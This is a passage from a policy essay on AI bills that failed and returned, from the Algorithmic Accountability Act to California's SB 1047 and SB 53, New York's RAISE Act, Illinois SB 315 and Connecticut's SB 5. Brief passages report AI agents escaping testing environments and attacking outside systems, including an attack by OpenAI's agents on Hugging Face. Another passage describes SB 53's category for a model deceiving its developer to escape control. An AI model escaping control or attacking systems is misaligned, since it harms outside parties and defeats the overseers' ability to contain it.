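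The small effort of reintroducing a bill and the chance to take a public position explain the pattern fairly well. After 2022 the sponsors had a finished text and allies among civil rights and consumer groups, and they were known as the members who worked on algorithmic bias. Bills on this subject are also often reintroduced and rarely pass.

The act also fits Kingdon's account, although such a fit is easy to find in hindsight. In 2022 Democrats held the presidency, the House and, by the vice-president's casting vote, the Senate, so the politics looked as favourable as they would get. But few voters were thinking about AI, and the bill got no committee vote. By 2023 the public was paying attention, but Republicans had taken the House. Downs's cycle cannot explain the first filing, which came during the stage when only specialists were worried. It better explains why the bill later had more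 competition, when many other members wanted an AI bill of their own.

There is some evidence that Congress responds selectively to public attention. Signé describes a 2024 study by Schiff that found that social media discussion of AI's economic effects influenced what Congress took up, but discussion of its ethics did not. That would put a bill about algorithmic bias at a disadvantage even in a year when AI was constantly in the news.

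### The ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much newer bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI (broadly, systems far more capable than people) and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

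The bill has not become law, and its sponsors had little reason to expect that it would in this Congress, because they filed it less than four months before the end of the term and Republicans held both chambers. Its immediate use was to associate its sponsors with the issue and circulate a complete text. Sanders repeated the demand in a Senate speech in early December, calling AI a national emergency, according to Newsweek (December 2026) in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

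In November, before the first bill had expired, Casar called a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). It would cover only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The findings of Crosson and colleagues suggest that narrowing the bill would improve its chances if that brings it closer to the middle of the chamber, which a shorter list of prohibitions does not guarantee. Members who object to a new department or a general pause might accept the narrower bill, but those who think any federal limit would help China will object to both.

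The sponsors' motives will be easier to judge in the next Congress than they were at the first filing. If Casar drops the pause and the department and recruits Republican cosponsors, the narrower bill will look like a serious attempt to pass a law. If Sanders and Casar also refile the full ban, it could set out their goal while the narrower bill serves as a basis for negotiation.

### Britain, Canada and South Korea

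In Britain, Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. It would have created an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and required companies that use AI to appoint a responsible officer. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it lapsed two weeks later when Parliament closed for the general election, before the Commons had debated it. Holmes reintroduced essentially the same bill on March 4, 2025. By the end of that year, the Lords had not held the second-reading debate, where members first discuss a bill's principles.

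Holmes belonged to the governing party when he introduced the first bill and to the opposition when he introduced the second, but neither bill had the government's backing. This supports the point that parties, and governments in particular, control what passes in a parliamentary system. Labour ministers had promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models, so the second bill also served as a reminder that they had not done so. Reintroducing the bill did not show new support for it. The Lords had passed the first bill, but that was weaker evidence of support than a vote in an American chamber, because ordinary members' bills often pass the Lords with little opposition and then run out of time in the Commons.

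Canada's Bill C-27 had government support but died when prorogation ended the session in January 2025. Companies had criticized its AI provisions as vague, and civil society groups had objected that the government consulted too little. Justin Trudeau, whose government had introduced the bill, then resigned as prime minister. After the April election, Mark Carney's government appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon. In June 2025, Solomon said that Canada had put too much weight on warnings and regulation, and that the government was re-examining the bill.

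Refiling C-27 would have taken little work, since the text existed and the same party was still in office, but the government now put economic growth first. Ease of refiling therefore cannot fully explain why bills return. An individual legislator can refile a bill to keep an issue under discussion, but a minister who introduces one commits the whole government to defending it.

South Korea is the only one of the five cases in which lapsed bills led to a law. Members of the National Assembly elected in 2020 filed several AI bills, and in February 2023 a subcommittee merged seven of them. Civil society groups objected to a principle in the merged text that would have let companies launch products first and face regulation later. The bills lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. In the next Assembly, members of both main parties filed new bills almost at once, and a committee combined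 19 bills into a single text without the disputed principle. The Assembly passed it on December 26, 2024, less than two weeks after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol over his attempt to impose martial law.

The AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It supports the industry and places duties on providers of generative AI and of "high-impact" AI, which is used in fields such as healthcare and hiring. The government gave companies a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

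This outcome fits the later version of Kingdon's theory better than the original. The Assembly had a problem and a supply of proposals for years, but it needed a package that both parties could support. The political crisis did not prevent agreement, which suggests that a window can open for an AI bill even during national political turmoil, if the bill is not part of the dispute. The merger also gave many members a share of the credit, whereas in the US only one member's name appears first on a successful bill.

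American bills can merge too, although it is harder to see. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing Policy Ideas*, used software to find passages that laws share with other bills. LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* reports that they found hundreds of connections between the final 900-page text of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, and bills that failed in the same Congress. The act's bill number had originally belonged to a seven-page measure on mortgage help for military personnel. A legislator whose AI bill never passes may still get part of it into law this way, but a count of reintroductions would record only failures.

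### When the author leaves

Refiling depends heavily on one person's commitment, but some bills return even after their author retires, dies or loses an election. González-Aller uses the term "legacy recycling" for a bill that another member takes up. Senator Paul Wellstone introduced the Senate version of the domestic abuse bill, and after he died in 2002, Senator Patty Murray sponsored it in four more Congresses. Representative Lois Capps won the seat of her late husband, Walter, and reintroduced his bill to end a Medicare waiting period for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease. A bill can also change sponsors for tactical reasons. A Democrat introduced the Child Support Responsibility Act when Democrats controlled Congress, and a Republican introduced it after control changed.

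How often this happens is unknown. González-Aller's main data follow each member's own titles, so a bill drops out of the series when it gains a new author. The examples suggest that having support beyond one member helps. The domestic abuse bill still had a House author, Lucille Roybal-Allard, when it lost its Senate one. An alliance of the Black, Hispanic and Asian Pacific American caucuses backed the health equity bill, so it did not depend on any single member.

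By that standard, the Algorithmic Accountability Act is fairly secure because it has long-standing authors in both chambers. The superintelligence ban also has an author in each chamber, but there is no record yet of anyone else taking it up. Holmes's bill depends most on a single person, although he is a life peer and so can't lose his seat in an election.

In Canada and South Korea, the handover to new officeholders changed the bills. Part of Canada's C-27 was a second attempt. Navdeep Bains, then industry minister, had introduced its privacy provisions in 2020, and his successor, François-Philippe Champagne, revised them and added the AI act in 2022. The proposal survived that change of minister, but it did not survive the change of prime minister in its old form. South Korea's bills survived the replacement of the entire legislature because enough members of both parties, along with the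 ministry responsible for technology, still wanted a law.

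## How did a vetoed California bill lead to laws on the most capable AI models?

California's SB 1047 is the clearest American case of a defeated AI bill that later led to a law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and signed a weaker successor, SB 53, exactly a year later. New York and Illinois then passed similar laws. In September 2026 Newsom asked state agencies how to restore some of what he had vetoed, and in December legislators filed bills that go further than SB 1047 in several respects.

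### What SB 1047 required

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its final text, listed in the AI policy database AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied the threshold of 10^26 operations only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered companies that trained such a model further, if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

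The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that ordinary people could reasonably find elsewhere.

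The vetoed bill would have required developers, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, they would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, they could not have released it. Developers would also have needed an outside audit every year from 2026, and would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

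The bill's general standard was reasonable care. To decide whether a developer had met it, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. A developer that followed its protocol perfectly could therefore still have broken the law if the protocol was poor.

The bill would have let the attorney general sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million. A court could also have ordered a company to stop.

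Wiener had already changed the bill's oversight body during the year. An earlier version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, gave oversight to a new Frontier Model Division inside a state agency. The final text replaced the division with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would approve regulations and guidance that the agency wrote. Other provisions protected whistleblowers, required data centre operators to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and started planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

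### The objections and the veto

The Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 in August, and the Senate accepted the amendments by 30 to 9.

Business groups also criticized the computing threshold, arguing that small companies could build risky models too. Others worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because a developer cannot shut down a copy on someone else's computer. The final text partly addressed this by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. But developers would still have had to take reasonable care that modified versions did not pose unreasonable risks, so publishing a model could have exposed them to lawsuits over other people's changes.

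A third objection was that the bill set a legal standard before anyone had agreed on how to measure the risk. Engineers can test whether a bridge will hold a given load, but in 2024 nobody had a comparable test for whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Supporters could answer that courts routinely apply the reasonable care standard to new technologies, and that the bill listed the factors a court should consider.

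Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give people "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

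These two complaints are in tension, since addressing the first would mean covering more models and addressing the second would mean regulating large models less. But Newsom accepted the bill's aim. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that the state might have to act alone if Congress did not act. He asked for a proposal based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

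Overriding the veto would have required a two-thirds vote in each house. The Senate's final vote on the bill had cleared that threshold, but the Assembly's fell six votes short. On the day of the veto, the bill's three sponsoring organisations promised to keep working on AI safety legislation, and two of them later sponsored SB 53.

### The expert group

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025. Wiener praised it and said it might influence SB 53, according to CalMatters.

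The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) came out on June 17. Extracts in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, show how the report's approach differed from SB 1047's. The report advised lawmakers to look at marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. It called for companies to disclose their risks and safety practices, and compared the present situation to that of tobacco companies that had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. It also supported whistleblower protection, outside evaluation, and a system that requires developers to report incidents and allows users to report them.

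The experts warned against relying on a single threshold to decide what a law covers, and said lawmakers should be able to change what the threshold measures as well as its value. They were especially wary of thresholds based on company size because a small firm can build an influential and risky model, and they gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

Legislators emphasized disclosure because rules based on little evidence may be useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave too little time to act. Requiring companies to publish their assessments and report incidents gives legislators better evidence without first having to decide what counts as safe. It also makes another bill likely, because the evidence is meant to help them decide whether stricter rules are needed.

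### How SB 53 grew and then shrank

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025. At first it kept only the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, which were among the least disputed parts of SB 1047. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0. In July, after the expert report, he added safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that he may have taken the report as a signal to go ahead.

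The July version was tougher than the eventual law. It would have required independent audits from 2030, set a maximum penalty of $10 million, and let the attorney general change which developers it covered. It also would have required companies to disclose whether they could shut down a model, but would not have required them to have that ability. The Assembly's privacy committee approved the bill 10 to 0.

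Amendments on September 5 removed the audits and the attorney general's rulemaking power and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. According to the committee's analysis, the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns".

SB 53 passed its final votes 29 to 8 in the Senate and 45 to 7 in the Assembly, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Fewer Assembly members opposed it than had opposed SB 1047, but neither house gave it more Yes votes. The legislature had already passed SB 1047, a much stronger bill, so it was the governor who changed his decision. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025.

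### The two texts compared

The table draws on AGORA's text of SB 1047 and the Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis of SB 53.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |
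| Harm targeted | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Company writes, publishes and follows its own framework |
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk remains | No ban; company publishes a report at release |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No requirement |
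| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Updating coverage | A state agency changes the thresholds, with the board's approval | The Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations to the legislature |
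| Data centre operators | Must identify large customers | No requirement |
| CalCompute | Included | Included |

The most important change was that SB 53 holds companies to their own safety plans rather than to a legal standard. Under SB 1047, a court could have found a company's plan inadequate. Under SB 53, the state can penalise a large developer for failing to publish a plan, breaking it or making false statements about it, but the law sets no minimum level of safety for the plan, so a company that promises less takes on a weaker duty. Publication does let outsiders criticise a weak plan, and no law had required companies to publish one before.

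The definition of a reportable incident also became narrower. SB 1047 covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting without a user's request or a failure of its controls. SB 53 lists four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape control in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

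Parts of SB 53 were at least as strong as the vetoed bill. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Such models can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has heard of them. Members of the public can also report incidents, and companies may satisfy some duties by complying with an equivalent federal rule that the office approves.

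SB 53 did little to answer Newsom's main written objection. It kept the 10^26 threshold, so it still leaves out smaller models, and it added the kind of company-size test that the expert group had warned against. Business groups pointed this out in a joint letter opposing the bill unless Wiener amended it. They also called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. Newsom signed the bill anyway, so his veto message is a poor guide to what he would accept. SB 53 differed from the vetoed bill most in how much it demanded of companies.

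### New York's RAISE Act

In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote another frontier model bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both chambers passed it in June 2025, before Wiener had expanded SB 53. The version they passed was closer to SB 1047. It barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same maximums SB 1047 would have set for a model that cost $100 million to train.

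Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will change it early the next year through a second bill, called a chapter amendment. This lets a governor narrow a bill without vetoing it. Bores and Gounardes could therefore negotiate over their existing bill, while Wiener had to start again with a new one in a new session.

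The rewritten act dropped the ban on release and lowered the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It adopted much of California's wording but kept New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the remaining differences minor but meaningful and think the convergence matters more. New York had also considered requiring audits, but it dropped the requirement during months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

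Although the process differed, both governors received a bill that set limits on releasing dangerous models and signed one that mainly requires companies to explain what they are doing. Once SB 53 was law, Hochul could also point to it as an existing standard. Companies already complying with it would find a similar New York law much easier to accept than a different one.

### Illinois adds audits

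Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. The act "closely mirrors" California's SB 53 and also draws on New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes. They also share the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer. KPMG's provision-by-provision comparison, *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), finds that only New York expressly exempts colleges doing academic research and the state's own research computing consortium.

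The findings of another Illinois frontier bill, on the Illinois General Assembly's site, also share wording with the findings of SB 53: "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". This suggests that at least that bill came from California's law or from a common draft.

SB 315 also restored the requirement for independent safety audits that had been lost in the two earlier states. It is the first American law to require such audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Large developers must have an outside auditor check every year whether they follow their own frameworks, but the law does not require the auditor to judge whether those frameworks are good enough. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later.

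GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as apparently "an intentionally coordinated set", with California providing transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois audits. The laws do fit together this way, but there may be a simpler explanation than coordination. California and New York both considered audits and dropped them, so Illinois may just be where an audit requirement finally passed. A legislator who copies an existing law can also argue that most of the bill is already in force elsewhere, which leaves more time to fight for one new provision.

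### Michigan's stalled bill

Copying a bill does not always produce a law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites Michigan's HB 4668 and a Massachusetts Senate bill, along with the three states' laws, as signs of agreement that developers should publish safety frameworks. Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, filed the Michigan bill in June 2025. It went to the House Judiciary Committee and has not become law. Michigan's legislature works in two-year sessions, so the bill expires at the end of 2026 unless both chambers pass it first.

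Party control may be part of the explanation. In California, New York and Illinois, Democrats held the governorship and both chambers when the laws passed. In Michigan, Republicans ran the House and Democrats the Senate, so any bill needed support from both parties. Party control cannot be the whole reason, because Lightner belonged to the House majority and her bill began in the House. Republican legislators also had to consider a Republican administration in Washington that opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Michigan is only one case, and a new bill filed in 2027 could do better.

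### California's second expert report and the December 2026 bills

SB 53 was always likely to need revision. Its findings say that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". It also requires the Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027. As training methods improve, a company may need less computing power to build an equally capable model, so some dangerous models would fall below a fixed computing threshold.

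Legislators first revived the outside checks that SB 53 had left out. In 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors. The state would have auditors available, even though SB 53 did not require anyone to hire them.

Newsom went further after AI agents from leading companies escaped testing environments and attacked outside systems. On September 18, he ordered state agencies to recommend ways to require outside evaluators and a "kill switch", and to widen incident reporting (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

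The agencies consulted a new group of four experts, none of whom had led the 2025 group, and published the new group's report in November. The experts recommended that the state set minimum standards for companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an emergency shutdown and, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cap recursive self-improvement. These recommendations for direct control came seventeen months after the 2025 report, which had led to a law about disclosure.

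Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will decide on any new bill. He has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Legislators filed several bills on December 7, the first day of the new session.

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would amend SB 53. Its author is Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee when it considered SB 53. Her page on the bill, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), sets out the main changes:

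- Developers would assess catastrophic risks before using a model internally as well as before releasing it.
- Evaluators assigned by the state would work inside large frontier developers.
- Companies would report incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were in imminent danger.
- The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders.

Those orders could suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The bill would also define a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Spending fits the purpose better than revenue because it would exclude an established company with little AI work and could include a well-funded start-up with few sales. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *RTFB* that the computing threshold would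 drop to 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's figure and the same as the European Union's.

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is more ambitious. It would make frontier developers publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and serving customers, and independent evaluators would check the figures. The Office of Emergency Services could limit the computing power used for frontier research and development, require a minimum share for reducing risks, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research.

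SB 1047 regulated how a company trained and released a particular model, whereas SB 27 would let the state control how fast a company develops new ones. Mowshowitz supports both AB 1 and SB 27, but considers AB 1 clearly good and SB 27 a risk that has become worth taking. Even some people who like other parts of SB 27 doubt that limits on shares of computing are the right tool. A company could meet a spending target without doing useful safety work, so this is a new form of the argument over SB 1047's threshold.

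In SB 11, other senators proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. White also reports, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, a bill on developers' liability, another subject largely dropped between SB 1047 and SB 53. Congress is considering a draft that could override some of these state requirements.

### Did the veto produce a better bill?

One view is that SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, led to laws on the most capable AI models. It would have judged companies against a standard that nobody yet knew how to measure. SB 53 drew on an expert report and mostly required things that leading developers were already doing. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, contrasted its disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. SB 53 became law and two other large states adopted similar laws, and these modest laws may do more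 good than a strong bill that no governor will sign.

The other view is that the veto removed the parts of SB 1047 that mattered, which made another bill inevitable. The events of 2026 support this view, particularly on incident reporting, because SB 53 was supposed to be good at collecting information. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says it is unclear whether any incident in the law's first year, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, met the threshold for a mandatory report. Much of what the public knows came from companies' voluntary disclosures. SB 1047's definition would more likely have covered such an event, if the model was large enough and the event had demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

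The veto explains only some of what the law lacked. Wiener left out the shutdown requirement, the ban on release and the reasonable care standard after Newsom had rejected them. The audits, the $10 million penalty and the attorney general's power to change coverage were still in SB 53 in the summer of 2025, after the experts had reported, and were dropped in the final weeks to reduce opposition. New York's negotiations had a similar result, although its governor never vetoed the bill. Repeated bargaining with governors and companies, of which the veto was the most visible part, therefore explains the weakening better than the veto alone.

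If Newsom had signed SB 1047, companies might have challenged it in court, or legislators might have weakened it before its audit rules were ready. Under the bill, state agencies would have kept revising the thresholds from 2027, so California would probably have returned to the subject anyway, but with a shutdown requirement and annual audits already in law.

On balance, the veto helped produce a bill that could pass and spread, but it did not produce a better safeguard against the dangers SB 1047 addressed. The strongest evidence is what Newsom himself asked for in 2026. AB 1 would now go further than SB 1047 by letting the Office of Emergency Services order a shutdown itself. SB 1047 would have required companies to be able to switch off their models, but the state would generally have had to seek a court order if a company refused to do so.

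## What changed between defeat and passage for bills on automated decisions?

Connecticut and California both enacted automated-decision bills in 2026 after earlier versions had failed. Each successful bill required less of companies than its predecessor and met some of the governor's objections. But narrowing alone was not enough in Connecticut, where the bill failed in 2025 even after losing its central duty. It became law a year later in a package with Governor Ned Lamont's own proposals. Colorado legislators passed a broad law first, then delayed it and replaced it before it took effect.

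### SB 2 fails twice in Connecticut

Senator James Maroney, a Connecticut Democrat who led a multistate working group of legislators on AI, began with a bill on the state government's own use of AI. Both chambers passed it easily in 2023 and Lamont signed it, according to CT Mirror.

Maroney's next bill, SB 2 of 2024, would have regulated private companies. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Setting the Stage*, developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems would have had to publish statements about those systems and take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Companies would also have had to tell people when they were dealing with AI. Connecticut Senate Democrats (2024) compared AI to social media, which they said had been lightly regulated and had harmed society in some ways.

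The bill kept its general framework through major changes that April, according to *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024), an article by CBIA, the state's business association. The Senate passed the bill 24 to 12 a week later, according to LegiScan's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Lamont threatened a veto, and House Speaker Matt Ritter did not call the bill for a vote.

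In 2025 Maroney filed a new SB 2 with a narrower definition of algorithmic discrimination. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had covered any condition in which an AI system "materially increases the risk" of unjustified treatment, while the 2025 version covered only uses that result in unlawful treatment. Under the 2024 wording, a hiring tool could count as discriminatory before it had harmed anyone, and even if the disadvantage it created was legal.

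The duty of reasonable care remained at first. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2025), the duty would have started in October 2026 and now also applied to "integrators", companies that build someone else's AI system into their own product. Lamont's economic development commissioner, Dan O'Keefe, told the committee, "I think we're too early here." MultiState's *The AI Balancing Act* (2025) reports that Lamont had his own bill that year to create an investment fund and a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies can test products under relaxed rules.

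That May, Maroney removed the language on algorithmic discrimination. The rewritten bill dealt mainly with disclosure to consumers, incentives for AI safety and worker retraining, according to Pluribus News' *AI regulation faces mounting hurdles*. The Senate passed it, Lamont again threatened a veto, and Ritter again did not call it for a vote.

Maroney gave up the bill's central duty and still did not get a House vote. A Speaker who expects a veto has little reason to make members vote publicly on a disputed bill, so Lamont was able to stop SB 2 twice without vetoing it. Because the House never voted on either version, nobody knows whether one had a majority there.

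Some of the bill's contents became law anyway. CT Mirror reports that the 2025 budget included $500,000 for an online AI academy. A new privacy law let people opt out of having their personal data used in significant automated decisions about housing, jobs, insurance and other subjects. A separate bill on AI in employment, SB 1484, cleared one committee but went no further. Employment was the most prominent part of Maroney's programme to return in 2026.

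### The deal that opened the House

For 2026, Maroney concentrated on AI in employment, companion chatbots and whistleblower protections. CT Mirror describes the new approach as regulating particular uses of AI more than particular users, which avoided most of the new business requirements that had stopped the earlier bills. The committee titled the bill, SB 5, "An Act Concerning Online Safety".

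The bill was better received than SB 2. Attorney General William Tong endorsed many of its ideas in the first days of the session. O'Keefe's department supported several parts, including the AI academy, but warned that the governor's budget did not cover some of them. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026), Rock Vitale, whose company helps businesses adopt AI, called the focus on employment decisions a "smart, focused approach".

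In April Maroney replaced the whole text with an amendment that added parts of two bills Lamont wanted. One part concerned a regulatory sandbox, which Lamont had sought since at least 2025, and the other restricted minors' use of social media and chatbots. Maroney also removed a requirement that employers give a "high-level statement" of the reasons for a decision against a worker or applicant. He told Pluribus News that the governor's office had asked for that change (*Connecticut legislators pass sweeping AI bill*).

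After the amendment, Lamont could not veto Maroney's rules without also losing his own. CT Mirror reports that this agreement made the House willing to take up the bill. The Senate passed it 32 to 4 on April 21, and the House passed it 131 to 17 on May 1.

Some Republicans had changed their minds too. Senator Paul Cicarella had spoken against SB 2 in committee the year before, but said that SB 5 would "do more good than any negative". In the House, several Republicans said the bill now addressed their worries about small businesses. Others still argued that the federal government should regulate AI, or that Connecticut would lose business to other states. Senator Rob Sampson complained that he had just received the text, after three or four complete rewrites in about a day.

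| | SB 2 (2024) | SB 2 (2025) | SB 5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule on automated decisions | Reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination | The same duty at first; mainly disclosure by the time of the Senate vote | Notice to workers and applicants |
| Decisions covered | Jobs, education, lending, healthcare and others | Jobs, education, lending, healthcare and others at first | Employment |
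| Main objectors | Lamont and business groups | Lamont, O'Keefe and some senators of both parties | Technology trade groups and some Republicans |
| Main concessions | Changes in April that kept the framework | Narrower definition, then removal of the duty of care and annual impact assessments | No explanation of adverse decisions; governor's proposals added |
| Senate | Passed 24–12 | Passed | Passed 32–4 |
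| House | No vote | No vote | Passed 131–17 |

The deal probably mattered more than the narrowing, because the narrowed 2025 bill had failed under the same governor and Speaker. But several things changed at once, including the attorney general's support and growing alarm about chatbots and children, so a different bill with the same concessions might not have won 131 votes.

### What SB 5 requires

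The employment rules start on October 1, 2027. An employer must give written notice before using automated technology as a "substantial factor" in decisions such as hiring, promotion or firing. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) defines the term as a score, ranking, recommendation or other factor that meaningfully alters the outcome. The notice must name the technology and describe its purpose and the personal data it will use.

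An applicant will learn that a machine influenced the decision, but not why the employer rejected them. The committee's version would also have let people examine and correct inaccurate data from third parties, but the legislature's analysis of the final bill lists no such right.

SB 5 prevents employers from using the technology as a defence against a discrimination complaint. Courts may consider whether an employer tested its system for bias, how good the tests were and what the employer did about the results. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice rules. For violations before the end of 2027, he may first give a company 60 days to fix the problem. The service workers' union SEIU 32BJ had asked legislators to let workers sue as well.

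The wider package requires companion chatbots to detect signs of suicide risk and refer users to help. It also protects employees who report catastrophic risks at frontier AI companies. This demands much less of those companies than the audits Illinois required two months later. The maximum civil penalty for breaking the whistleblower rules is $1,000 per violation.

Lamont signed SB 5 on May 27, 2026, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) and the legislature's separate list of bills passed. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) wrongly gives May 11, which is when the bill received its public act number. Lamont's office announced the signing on June 2, which could be mistaken for the signing date.

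### The working group and the 2027 session

"It is a start, it's not an end point," Maroney told Pluribus News before the House vote. SB 5 creates a working group that must report by February 1, 2027, early in the next legislative session. The group must propose legislation on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks, and on labels for AI-generated content on social media. It must also review other states' AI laws and bills and suggest further legislation.

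The group will also consider some subjects that go well beyond SB 2. It will recommend how to divide liability when an AI agent acts for a small business and develop proposals for a special court for technology cases.

The group held its first meeting around the start of September 2026. Its co-chairs include Maroney and Representative Roland Lemar, who lead the General Law Committee. Members agreed to sort the state's existing AI policies under the headings "start, stop, continue", according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Connecticut’s AI Working Group Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026). The "stop" heading allows for repealing rules as well as adding them.

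SB 5 only orders a plan for Lamont's sandbox, although his office described the act as establishing one. By January 1, 2028, the economic development department must recommend any legislation needed to carry out the plan.

### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

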